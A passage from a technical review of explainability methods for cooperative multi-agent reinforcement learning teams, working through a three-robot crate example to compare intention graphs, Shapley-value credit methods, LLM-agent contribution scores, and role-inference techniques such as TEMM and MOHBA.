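The sum runs over all paths p from s to a state in which the agent can fulfil the desire, and a_d is the desired action. If B, having perceived the signal, goes to the crate with probability 0.9 and lifts with probability 0.8 once there, its intention to lift is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The user sets a threshold above which an intention counts. At 0.5, the engineer can say that B intends to lift, but at 0.8 she cannot. With a lower threshold, the method explains more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the intentions go unfulfilled. In one Overcooked kitchen, an agent trained to work with humans never entered a state where it could fulfil the desires under test, so the method could not explain any of its behaviour.

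The method justifies an action by the rise in intention that follows. When B sets off, its intention rises from 0.72 to 0.80. In a published example, an agent holding a dish at a finished pot had an intention of 0.82 to deliver soup, and its next action, picking up the soup, was expected to add just 0.01. Small rises are typical of dependable agents because the intention already includes the agent's own likely choices. If B always went to the crate, its intention would be 0.80 before and after it set off, so the rise would be zero even though the move would be just as necessary.

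*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) addresses a related weakness, which is that an intention value mixes what the agent tends to choose with how often the environment lets it succeed. For example, if one robot sets out for the crate half the time and reaches it on 80% of its attempts, while another always sets out and reaches it on 40%, both have an intention value of 0.4 for reaching the crate. Montese therefore defines potential intention as the highest value the agent could attain if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. This is 0.8 for the first robot, which could reach the crate more often by always setting out, and 0.4 for the second, which already does so.

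In a team, "what the world allows" includes the other agents. If B's potential intention to lift is low, the way may be blocked or A may rarely turn up, and the number does not show which. Montese's paper, a three-page outline of doctoral research that reports no experiments, also proposes to map how an agent's intentions help or hinder one another, which earlier policy graphs could not do.

A deeper objection is that the definition does not distinguish goals from side effects. B's trips to the crate always run down its battery, so if a user proposed "make a move with a low battery" as a desire, B would score highly on it. Only the user's common sense rules out this hypothesis. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the method to self-driving cars, where people also supply the hypotheses, such as letting a pedestrian cross. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues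 acknowledge that questions about what would have happened otherwise require a causal model, which frequencies alone do not provide.

### Agents that state their own reasons

Agents built on language models can give reasons for their actions in words. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such statements are reliable. Six language models released in 2025 played poker against each other and against five programs with fixed playing styles. The models were opponents rather than teammates, but like B they had to act on partial information about the others.

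Wang and colleagues collected three kinds of evidence. Before each action, the agent wrote a short reason and a structured record of its decision. After each hand, it updated a profile of every opponent, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. Language models and a rule-based program then audited the decisions against facts such as the odds of winning. They labelled a stated reason as rationalised if it contradicted the action or the facts, was implausible, or left out important beliefs.

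The language-model and rule-based auditors disagreed on at least 22% of the 2,427 decisions, since the language models flagged 43% of the stated reasons as rationalised and the rules flagged 21%. The language models flagged 31% before any shared cards were on the table and 61% to 65% afterwards, when the decisions were more complicated.

The rules probably did not measure the quality of the agent's reasons. They flagged all 278 high-risk actions and 11% of the others, so more than half of their flags fell on high-risk actions. Wang and colleagues also write that the rules assess only executed decisions, which would mean that they checked how the agent played and not the reasons it gave. The language models used as auditors did read the reasons, but their audits were less reliable in complex situations, where explanations are most needed.

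The evidence about beliefs is stronger because it comes from an intervention. Wang and colleagues changed one trait in an agent's profile of its opponent and kept the rest of the situation the same. The agent's action changed in about a quarter of cases, and nearly 90% of those changes were in the expected direction. The profiles therefore influence decisions, although some influence is to be expected when the profile is part of the agent's input.

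Such audits would not catch the error in the crate example. If B were a language model and wrote "I am lifting because A is at the crate", the statement would match both its action and the facts, and an auditor who saw the whole scene would probably accept it. To find out that B was responding to the signal, the auditor would have to know what B had perceived, or block the signal and let B decide again.

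## Measuring what each agent contributed

Contribution methods measure how much an agent helped by comparing the team's reward with the reward it would have received if that agent had been absent or had acted differently. An explanation of why B lifted the crate does not include this measurement, and the shared reward cannot replace it. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) points out that the shared reward is the same after a useful action, a redundant one and one with no effect. Contribution methods leave the trained policies unchanged, unlike value decomposition, which assigns credit as part of training.

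These methods fall between those that explain a decision and those that describe the team. They take a result for the whole team, such as its reward for a run, and compute a separate number for each agent.

### Dividing 12 points among three robots

The simplest measure of a robot's contribution is how much reward the team loses when that robot is removed. Without A the reward falls from 12 to 0, without B it falls to 6, and without C it stays at 12, so the losses are 12, 6 and 0. They add up to 18, more than the team earned, because the 6 points lost without B are also among the 12 lost without A. The losses also do not reflect C's value as a reserve, since removing C makes no difference as long as B is there.

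Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, avoid both problems. Imagine that the robots join the team one at a time, and credit each with the rise in reward when it joins. A robot's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
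| B, A, C | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The general formula for agent i in a team N of n agents is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and v(S) is the reward that group earns. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. C raises the reward of only one group, A alone, by 6. That group has a weight of 1/6, so C's value is 1.

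According to *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the Shapley value is the only method with four desirable properties: the shares add up to the total; agents that add the same amount to every group get equal shares; an agent that never changes the reward gets nothing; and if the team has two rewards, each agent's share of the combined reward is the sum of its shares of the two. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) apply the formula to a single agent, with the features it observes as the players.

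C's value of 1 does not predict how much C will help. If A always works and B fails in a fraction p of runs, C raises the average reward by 6p, which equals 1 only if B fails in one run out of six. If B fails in one run out of ten, C adds an average of 0.6 points per run. The Shapley values for a particular run can also differ. When B breaks down, the team earns 6, and the values for that run are 3 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C.

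### Estimating the shares by simulation

An exact calculation needs the reward of every possible group, which means 8 groups for three robots and 1,048,576 for twenty. Since results vary from run to run, each group also needs many runs. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, made an early attempt to apply Shapley values to trained teams by Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces the full calculation with random samples:

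1. For agent i, draw a random group that includes it.
2. Simulate one run with this group and one with the same group minus i.
3. Record the difference in the team's reward.
4. Repeat M times and average the differences.

With five agents and M = 1,000, this took about ten hours on a six-core processor. The random draw has to follow the weights in the formula. Drawing every group equally often would give the crate robots 7.5, 4.5 and 1.5, which add up to 13.5 instead of 12.

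Most simulators cannot delete an agent mid-task, so Heuillet and colleagues simulated its absence in three ways. The agent did nothing (a no-op), acted at random, or copied the actions of a randomly chosen teammate still in the group.

In a game where three predators of different speeds chased one prey, the predators' order by estimated Shapley value matched their order by speed and by number of catches. When the predators were equally fast, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. In Harvest, six agents gathered apples and had to avoid stripping the trees bare. One agent's value was close to zero, and replays showed it wandering without harvesting. When Heuillet and colleagues removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. A near-zero Shapley value is better evidence of uselessness than a removal loss of zero, because a reserve like C has no removal loss but still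 has a positive Shapley value.

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, proposed a score called Agent Importance. At each time step they copied the simulator once per agent, made that agent do nothing in its copy, and compared the resulting reward with the actual reward for that step. An agent's score is the average difference over all steps. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents, which makes it faster than computing exact Shapley values. Those took about two hours for a single step with 20 agents.

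Mahjoub and colleagues also compared Agent Importance scores with individual rewards that the simulator recorded but the agents never saw. The two correlated strongly in both a foraging game and a simulated warehouse. When three foragers had fixed skill levels of 1, 2 and 3, the scores ranked them in the correct order.

However, Agent Importance uses only the reward of the current step. While A searches for the crate, the reward is zero whether A moves or not, so A gets credit only on delivery. The check against individual rewards would not reveal this weakness. In the warehouse, for example, robots earn a reward only when they deliver something, so the individual rewards also give no credit for the earlier steps.

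### EMAI: learning which agents can act at random

Heuillet and colleagues stress that their averages cannot explain a single episode or action. EMAI, a method that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, introduced, scores every agent at every time step. An agent counts as important at a given moment if the team's reward would change a lot were it to act at random. Testing every combination of agents and moments would take too long, so EMAI trains a second team to find out which agents can safely act at random:

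1. The original policies π stay fixed. EMAI needs to know only what each agent observes and does, not how its network works inside.
2. The average reward over 500 runs gives an estimate of J(π), the original team's expected reward.
3. Each original agent gets a "masking agent", which receives the same observation and chooses 0 or 1. If it chooses 0, the original agent's action goes ahead. If it chooses 1, a random action takes its place.
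4. The masking agents' policies, πᶿ, should leave the team's reward almost unchanged. The objective is to minimise |J(π) − J(πᶿ)|.
5. Masking nobody would achieve this perfectly, so at each step the masking team also receives a bonus of β for every agent it masks.
6. After training, a low probability of masking marks an important agent.

The masking agents learn much like a QMIX team, but their loss has two parts. The first is the usual error in predicting future reward, including the bonus. The second is the squared gap between J(π) and the predicted reward without the bonus.

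For the crate team, suppose that each mask lasts a whole run, that a robot acting at random has the same effect as an absent one, and that masking a robot adds the bonus β once per run. Masking only C yields 12 + β, and masking all three robots yields 3β. As long as β is below 6, the best choice is to mask only C. A and B then look equally important, although their Shapley values are 7 and 4. With a larger bonus, all three robots would be masked, and the masks would not show any difference in importance.

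Because EMAI scores each moment, it could show when the reserve matters, which a single average cannot. When B breaks down, C can observe that B is missing, so with a small enough bonus C's masking agent can learn not to randomise C in those runs. Interchangeable agents are a harder case. If either B or C would do equally well, the masking team could randomise one of them but would then have to avoid randomising the other, so two equally useful robots would get very different scores.

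Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks against three baselines. StateMask identifies the moments that matter for one agent and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A value-based method estimates importance from learned values such as those in QMIX, and a gradient-based method uses the sensitivity of the network's outputs. To measure fidelity, Chen and colleagues randomised the actions of whichever agent a method ranked highest at each step. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising an agent picked by chance, so a score of 1 means the method did no better than chance.

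They also used the rankings to repair policies. They stored observations and actions from runs with high rewards. When the top-ranked agent later met a similar observation but chose a different action, the stored action replaced its choice. The table compares EMAI with the best of the three baselines on each measure:

| Task | Fidelity: EMAI | Fidelity: best baseline | Reward gained by repair: EMAI | Reward gained by repair: best baseline |
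|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 4.34 | 2.87 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 1.86 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Football, counterattack | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 0.07 |
| Football, 3 against 1 with keeper | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Particle world, spread | 2.83 | 2.39 | 12.57 | 10.56 |
| Particle world, reference | 3.63 | 2.86 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

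Chen and colleagues report a relative gain in fidelity of 11% to 118% over the three baselines. Compared with only the best baseline for each task, the gain was 11% to 51%.

The fidelity test favours EMAI because it randomises actions, and the masking agents learn to predict the effect of random actions. The repairs provide more independent evidence because they replace an action with a better one. EMAI led on all seven tasks, although on the last one the standard deviation (1.11) was larger than the gain. Chen and colleagues also added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations, and rewards fell by 14% to 289% more when EMAI chose the agent than when a baseline did.

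Chen and colleagues also showed 36 people replays with the important agents marked, and 75% found EMAI's choices closest to their intuition. In a football attack, for example, EMAI marked the player with the ball, then the one running to receive it, and finally the scorer. This sequence is easy to follow, but people's intuitions about a team can be wrong. *MAGIC-MASK* also randomises actions, but it identifies critical moments and does not divide the outcome among the agents.

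### MACIE and its synergy index

Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, wanted to measure both what each agent contributes and what agents achieve only together. MACIE fits a causal model to recorded runs and uses it to predict the outcome if one agent had acted at random. The difference from the real outcome is that agent's contribution, and an optional step converts the contributions into Shapley values. The synergy index compares the team's outcome Y with what the agents achieve when only one of them follows its policy and the others act at random:

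SI = [ Y(team) − Σ Y(i alone) ] / max( Y(team), Σ Y(i alone) )

If robots acting at random again have the same effect as absent ones, the index for the crate team is (12 − 0)/12 = 1, the highest value it can take when rewards are positive. But adding a constant to every run's reward changes the index. If every run earned 3 extra points regardless of what the robots did, the team would get 15 and the three single robots 9 in total, so the index would fall to 0.4 even though the robots behaved the same way.

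Negative rewards cause a worse problem. Weinberg reports the strongest synergy, 0.461, in a navigation task where the team's average outcome was −73.4. When the team outcome is negative, the formula as printed gives a positive index only if the team did worse than the sum of its single agents. Unless the program used a different formula, the result indicates the opposite of synergy. The same objection applies to the traffic task, where the index was 0.335 and the average outcome was −4.5.

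MACIE scores a pair of agents by taking the loss when both are replaced and subtracting their individual contributions. With removal losses as the contributions, the score has the wrong sign for two pairs. A and B score 12 − 12 − 6 = −6, which MACIE would label interference or redundancy, although neither earns anything without a partner. B and C score 12 − 6 − 0 = +6, which it would label cooperation, although C is B's substitute.

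Weinberg also claims that MACIE attributes outcomes accurately, but none of the four test environments came with known correct contributions. Weinberg's evidence is that the scores varied little between random seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.05, and that the more skilled agent in a two-agent grid world scored higher (5.33 against 4.87). Stable scores can still be wrong, and one correct ranking of two agents is weak support. The agents followed simple greedy policies, and 7 of the 10 had negative contributions, meaning that their teams would have done better if they had acted at random. Estimating Shapley values by sampling was also unnecessary with at most three agents, since MACIE drew 12 to 15 groups when only 4 or 8 existed.

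### Teams of language-model agents

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, studied how much contribution scores depend on the design of the method. They define a score by three choices: which behaviour to measure, which groups of agents to compare, and what to do to the agent under test. They studied teams of four or five language-model agents, some with an additional coordinator, working on planning, office tasks, research and programming.

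They compared four ways of changing an agent: removing it, asking a language model to guess what would happen without it, giving it a different underlying model, and improving its prompt. In planning teams with a coordinator, removal concentrated importance on a few agents, since the team could hardly function without the coordinator. Replacing the underlying model spread importance much more evenly, scoring 0.93 compared with 0.58 for removal, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even.

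The language model's guesses took little compute, but they disagreed with real runs in 30% to 52% of planning cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the smaller team failed. Stronger models were not consistently more accurate.

The choice of groups often mattered less. Removing one agent at a time gave rankings fairly similar to those from Shapley values, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The office team was an exception, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.50, because two of its agents had the same role. Removing either one changed little, so removal scores were close to zero for most agents, while Shapley values included the duplicates' contributions to smaller groups. C's removal loss of 0 differs from its Shapley value of 1 for the same reason.

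The ranking of agents could almost reverse when the behaviour under study changed. Lu and colleagues replaced the underlying models in a team of agents that gives medical advice, and measured both diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning. The original models of three agents lowered the ethics score and contributed little to diagnosis. Replacing those models raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered it by 4.6 points.

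A score based on one kind of change can also be less useful for predicting the effect of another. Lu and colleagues improved the prompt of one agent in each of their other teams. The average success rate was 44.2% when they chose the agent using removal scores and 48.0% when they used scores based on prompt changes.

### What the absent agent does instead

Teams of robots have the same problem, because "without B" can mean that B stands still, acts at random or copies a teammate. Suppose B and C start side by side, with C next to the only path to the crate. If C moves at random, it blocks the path in three runs out of four, and the team then earns nothing. B is further from the path and blocks nobody. If either robot copies the other's movements, it reaches the crate with it. The table shows how many of the 12 points the team loses when one robot is "absent":

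| What the absent robot does | Loss for A | Loss for B | Loss for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Acts at random | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Copies a teammate | 12 | 0 | 0 |

B matters more than C if the absent robot stands still, but less if it acts at random. C's loss of 9 correctly measures the damage C could do with a faulty controller, but not how much C helps. Copying makes B look useless because B's body still reaches the crate, even though B no longer decides anything.

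Heuillet and colleagues simulated an agent's absence in three ways: having it do nothing, act at random, or copy a teammate. The three gave broadly consistent rankings of the agents' contributions but very different sizes. In Harvest, the average gap was 73.1 reward units between doing nothing and copying, and 20.5 between acting at random and copying. Heuillet and colleagues recommend doing nothing as the most faithful option, because agents that act at random strip trees or run into the edge of the map. This is a sensible choice for measuring how much an agent helps, but their comparison with exact Shapley values cannot confirm that it is the most faithful, since the exact values also depend on what absent agents do. An idle agent is also not truly absent because, as Mahjoub and colleagues note, it can still block other agents and appears in their observations.

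*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which divides credit among time steps instead of agents, describes two further options. Replacing an action with one from a fixed reference policy shows the improvement over that policy, while resampling it from the agent's own policy shows whether the action mattered compared with what the agent usually does. Resampling would be uninformative for a robot that always does the same thing in the same situation, because the resampled action would be identical and the original action would receive zero credit.

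Any stand-in can also put the team in situations it never encountered in training. Suppose B learned its policy in runs where a signal always meant that A had found the crate. If A acts at random, it may send signals from anywhere, and B's response is unpredictable. The measured loss may then include B's errors in response to unfamiliar signals as well as the loss of A's contribution. This problem affects Shapley values more than single removals because they include groups in which most of the team is absent. Training a new team without A would avoid the unfamiliar situations, but it would measure how well other robots can learn to manage without A, not how much this team relies on it.

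The best stand-in depends on what the engineer wants to know. An idle robot is a reasonable model of a dead battery, a robot that acts at random is a reasonable model of a faulty controller, and a robot running an older policy is a reasonable model of a cancelled software update. If she has no particular failure in mind, she can try several stand-ins and trust only the parts of the ranking that stay the same.

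Credit for single actions can be checked more directly. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* restores a saved moment, tries each of one agent's possible actions, and runs the episode to its end many times for each. It then compares the measured credit with the credit a trained network assigned to the same actions. This supplies the known answers that MACIE's tests lacked, but it requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same moment.

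### What a contribution score leaves out

A contribution score does not show why an agent acted. B would have the same Shapley value of 4 whether it followed A's signal, watched A directly or drove to the crate at a fixed time, as long as every group of robots earned the same reward.

The score also doesn't show which teammates an agent's effect passed through. Removing A takes away its search, its signal and its pushing together. If the engineer leaves A in place and only stops its signal from reaching B, B stays away, C steps in and the team earns 6. Half of the 12 points lost without A therefore depend on A's effect on B, but neither A's removal loss nor its Shapley value shows this.

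C's score of 1 does not even show that C is the reserve, because a robot that added one point to every group would have the same score. The individual gains behind the average are more informative, since they show that C adds 6 points when it joins A without B and nothing otherwise.

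## Inferring roles and team strategies from recorded behaviour

C is a reserve because it waits, goes to the crate, and then lifts if B has not come or returns if B has. Methods for finding such patterns of behaviour produce groups of agents, groups of runs, or a schedule of what the team does and when.

The word "role" has several meanings in this literature. A designer can impose roles before training, a learning algorithm can create role variables during training, and an analyst can infer roles afterwards from a team trained without them. Only inferring roles afterwards helps an engineer who receives three trained networks, but much of the evidence comes from teams with imposed roles.

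### Roles that a designer imposes

MOISE is a model for describing organisations of agents. According to *MOS-2* (2015), a role in MOISE is a set of constraints that an agent follows while it plays the role, and a mission is a set of coherent goals to which an agent can commit. Permissions and obligations link roles to missions. For example, a designer could give C the role "reserve", which forbids C from lifting while B is at the crate, and permit agents in that role to join the mission of delivering the crate.

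Soulé and colleagues brought a later version, MOISE+, into reinforcement learning. Their framework, MOISE+MARL, enforces the designer's specification in three ways:

- A role action guide lists the actions that a role allows, given the agent's history and current observation. Each has a "hardness" between 0 and 1. At 1, the agent can choose only from the list.
- A role reward guide subtracts a penalty when the agent acts outside the list.
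- A goal reward guide adds a bonus when the agent's history contains a sequence of events that marks a goal.

With a hardness of 1, C never lifts beside B because the rules of its training forbade it, so the reason doesn't have to be inferred. Teams trained with roles also earned 12% to 23% more reward in four test environments than teams trained without them. But the designer has to know a good division of labour in advance.

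### Role variables that training creates

Two methods from 2020, ROMA and RODE, leave the division of labour to the learning algorithm. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, represent a role as a list of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. A network f computes the distribution's mean and spread from the agent's current observation:

(μᵢ, σᵢ) = f(oᵢ),  ρᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, σᵢ)

A second network turns the role ρᵢ into the weights of agent i's own Q-network, so agents with similar roles have similar policies. Training minimises

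L = L_TD + λ_I L_I + λ_D L_D

L_TD is the usual error in predicting the team's reward. L_I makes roles identifiable. It is low when the role computed from an agent's current observation agrees with another network's estimate from the agent's past trajectory, which discourages roles that change at every step. L_D makes roles specialised. For each pair of agents, it rewards either a role that matches the other agent's trajectory or a high score from a learned measure of how much their trajectories differ. Because high difference scores are also penalised, the loss favours a small number of distinct roles.

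This loss does not reward roles for being recognisable to a person. In one StarCraft battle, the role numbers reflected the units' positions at the first step, their remaining health at step 8 and both at step 19. This makes sense for deciding which unit should take enemy fire, but such a role describes an agent's situation at one moment and not over a whole run, as "reserve" does for C.

In RODE, a role is a restricted set of actions together with a policy for using them. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, find the sets and assign them as follows:

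1. A network learns to represent each action as a vector. From this vector, the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, it must predict the agent's next observation and the team's reward.
2. K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages, groups the action vectors. Each cluster becomes the action set of one role.
3. A role selector gives each agent a role every c steps. It scores a role by comparing a summary of the agent's history with the average vector of the role's actions.
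4. Until the next assignment, the agent can choose only from its role's actions.

The loss in the first step trains the model to predict what actions do. The losses for the selector and the role policies train them to predict the team's return, with the selector's loss computed over c steps at a time. RODE had the best results on 10 of 14 StarCraft maps, including all nine hard and very hard ones.

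A set of actions such as "attack enemies of this type" is easier to read than ROMA's numbers, but it would not separate B from C, because both robots wait, approach, lift and carry, only at different times. *R3DM* (2025) comes closer to separating them by rewarding roles that help to predict an agent's next k steps beyond what its past already shows. Once B and C have both approached the crate, their pasts look alike, and they differ only in what they do next.

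All these methods build the role into the agent, so the role influences what the agent does. A team trained with plain QMIX has no role variable, so an analyst has to infer roles from the team's behaviour.

### How TEMM infers an organisation

TEMM, short for Trajectory-based Evaluation in MOISE+MARL, is the part of Soulé and colleagues' framework that works backwards from behaviour to an organisation. It describes a trained team in the vocabulary that MOISE+ offers to designers:

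1. Record the team over many test episodes, and give each kind of observation and action a label.
2. Compare the agents' histories and group them by hierarchical clustering, which merges the most similar histories first and then builds larger groups from smaller ones. A role is a policy whose agents' histories all contain a common longest sequence.
3. Combine what all agents observe at each moment into a joint observation, and link successive joint observations in a graph. K-means measures how close they are and so finds clusters of similar team trajectories.
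4. From the successful runs in a cluster, select joint observations as goals, for example a narrow set through which the team always seems to pass.
5. Define a mission as a set of goals that one or more agents achieve.
6. Link roles to missions. A role has an obligation if its agents fulfil that mission's goals and no others during a certain period, and a permission if they may also fulfil other goals.
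7. Calculate the organisational fit. Its structural part measures the gap between the agents' sequences and those of the inferred roles. Its functional part measures the gap between the agents' joint observations and the inferred goals.

For the crate team, "two robots are holding the crate" would be a natural goal, since every successful run passes through it.

Soulé and colleagues define one role as inheriting from another if the first role's common sequence is contained in the second's. This definition looks reversed, because the role "lift, carry" would inherit from "approach, lift, carry", while in most such schemes the more specific role inherits from the more general one.

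### A tie among three robots

Suppose the engineer records one ordinary run of the crate team, with one label per stage:

| Robot | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find | Call | Lift | Carry |
| B | Wait | Approach | Lift | Carry |
| C | Wait | Approach | Stand by | Return |

A and B share "lift, carry", B and C share "wait, approach", and A and C share nothing. If the engineer wants two roles, {A, B} with {C} and {A} with {B, C} are equally good, because each pair has two stages in common. The first grouping separates the robots that carry from the one that doesn't, and the second separates a finder from two robots that wait for a call. Both groupings describe the run accurately, but a clustering program will return only one of them, perhaps because of the order in which the robots appear in the file.

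Small changes to the labels break the tie. If the engineer splits "carry" into "carry" and "put down", A and B share three stages and are grouped together. If she instead splits "approach" into "turn" and "drive", the same happens to B and C. If she uses one label per time step and A needs a long time to find the crate, B and C share a long row of "wait" labels, which may outweigh everything else.

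A fit score does not show which grouping is right either. A simple one is the share of each robot's sequence that its role's common sequence covers, averaged over the robots. In either grouping, two robots have half of their stages covered and the third has all of them, so the score is two thirds. With one role for all three robots, the score is 0. With a separate role for each, it is a perfect 1, but only because each robot is compared with itself. A score of this kind therefore rises as the analyst allows more roles.

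More runs help, but they also expose a deeper difficulty. Suppose B breaks down in one run out of ten, and C's sequence in that run is "wait, approach, lift, carry", exactly what B does in the other nine. A method that clusters individual histories will group this sequence with B's nine and put C's other nine in a separate group. The two groups correspond to two behaviours, "partner" and "bystander", and C switches between them. C's role as a reserve is the rule for when it switches, which no single sequence contains. To find that rule, the analyst has to keep all of C's runs together and identify what distinguishes the runs in which C lifts.

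### What organisational fit measures

Soulé and colleagues tested TEMM on teams trained with and without imposed roles and goals. In each environment, they used the algorithm that had earned the most reward when no roles or goals were imposed. The consistency score compares the trained behaviour with the specification the designers imposed.

| Environment and algorithm | Fit without imposed roles | Fit with imposed roles | Consistency |
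|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, MADDPG | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Overcooked, MAPPO | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Warehouse, QMIX | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Cyber-defence, COMA | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The paper describes the change in predator-prey as a 44% increase, but the difference is 0.44 points, a relative increase of about 102% over 0.43. The paper's 89% figure for Overcooked is a relative increase, so the two percentages are not comparable.

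The fit scores rose in every environment. Soulé and colleagues also watched the agents in environments they could visualise, such as predator-prey, and found that they behaved as their roles required. TEMM can therefore detect structure imposed on a team. But with a hardness of 1, agents could choose only the actions their roles allowed, and they earned bonuses for reaching the designers' goals, which made strong regularities inevitable. Recovering these regularities is a necessary test for TEMM, but it is much easier than finding the roles that emerge in a team without such rules. The unconstrained teams had no known division of labour against which to check TEMM's results.

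Most of the increase came from the goals. Soulé and colleagues also trained teams with roles but no explicit goals, and these scored 0.56 in predator-prey, 0.58 in Overcooked and 0.61 in the warehouse. Roles alone account for 0.10 to 0.13 of the total increases of 0.40 to 0.44. This is unsurprising, since half of the measure concerns goals, but it makes a high fit score weaker evidence of roles than its name suggests.

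The scale is also unclear. Soulé and colleagues define the fit as the sum of its structural and functional parts. Both start from gaps, where a larger number would mean a worse match. In their informal description, they do not explain how they convert the gaps into a score where higher is better, or why the sums stay below 1. They also do not report the fit of agents that act at random, so it is hard to tell whether 0.43 indicates a loose organisation or none.

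Regular behaviour alone can also produce high fit. Three robots that drive in the same circle in every run would have long common sequences and predictable joint observations, so they would fit a one-role organisation almost perfectly without any division of labour. To show that an inferred role is more than a regularity, the engineer would have to intervene. If C is a reserve, holding B back should make C lift, and a replacement robot with C's behaviour should fill the gap equally well.

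The clustering needs manual settings, and Soulé and colleagues recommend that users study the resulting roles and goals closely and remove any remaining disturbances by hand. This is reasonable advice for an analyst who knows the task, but in a test it could let someone who knows the imposed roles steer the result towards them. Soulé and colleagues acknowledge a different bias. They designed the specifications to cover every observation, so the agents never met a situation without a rule.

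They also conclude that agents trained with QMIX behave less consistently than those trained with policy-based methods, which would make their roles harder to infer. The table gives little support for this, because QMIX's consistency score of 0.88 was higher than MADDPG's 0.81, and each algorithm ran in a different environment.

TEMM takes a lot of computation, which may rule it out for real-time use. Its developers have since included a tool called Auto-TEMM in CybMASDE, their platform for designing multi-agent systems, but the paper introducing the platform reports no results for the tool.

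### Team behaviour and individual behaviour together

MOHBA, an older method introduced in *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), handles C's switching better because it describes each run at two levels. It learns only from recorded states and actions, without needing the rewards or policies, and the recordings may come from many different teams.

MOHBA assigns each run one code z for the behaviour of the team and one code zᵢ for the behaviour of each agent. Both are short lists of numbers. The team's code determines which individual codes are likely, and each agent's code, together with the current state, determines its actions. Training maximises

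E[ Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s, zᵢ) ] − β E[ Σ KL( q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ p(zᵢ | z) ) + KL( q(z | τ) ‖ p(z) ) ]

Here τ is the trajectory of the whole team, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term rewards codes from which the model can reproduce the recorded actions. The second keeps two estimates of an agent's code close together, one from the full recording and one from the team's code alone, which forces the team's code to carry information about the individuals. The third keeps the team codes near a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, and β sets the weight of both KL terms.

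A coordination game showed why both levels are useful. Two agents each moved to region A or region B, and they earned a reward unless both chose B. Omidshafiei and colleagues collected 20,000 trajectories from 50 training runs. MOHBA found two behaviours for each agent, which could combine in four ways, but only three clusters for the team, because the agents had learned only the three rewarded combinations. Clustering each agent separately would not have revealed that the fourth combination was absent.

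It also showed that one team kept switching between two joint behaviours during training. The individual codes indicated that the switches came from changes in agent 1's behaviour, while agent 0's had settled.

Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with two simpler models, a recurrent network that predicts the next action and a version of MOHBA without the individual codes. They measured the error in reproducing actions and how far the runs in a cluster lie from their average. Lower values are better on both measures.

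| Model | Action error, three-hill task | Spread, three-hill task | Action error, coordination game | Spread, coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 4.8 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Team code only | 6.9 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| MOHBA | 1.3 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.16 |

In the three-hill task, each of three agents climbs one of three hills. The individual codes made MOHBA much better at reproducing actions but did not make its team clusters noticeably tighter. They are useful for identifying which agent is responsible for a difference between clusters.

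The most demanding test used hide-and-seek policies that OpenAI had published with descriptions such as "fort building" and "ramp use". Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 100 games from each of four policies, mixed them and trained MOHBA without the labels. When plotted, the clusters corresponded well to the four labels, although the paper gives no numerical score for the match. The labels belong to whole policies from different stages of training, so the result shows that MOHBA can tell teams apart, but it is weaker evidence that MOHBA can find roles within one team.

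In the crate example, if breakdowns were common enough, MOHBA might put runs with a breakdown and ordinary runs into separate team clusters, with C's individual code changing between them. An engineer who saw this would be close to recognising C as a reserve, but she would have to supply that label herself. MOHBA also reconstructs each agent's actions from the full state of the world, so its model of C, like the formula for when B lifts, may rely on something the robot cannot perceive.

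### MEASE: a strategy as a schedule

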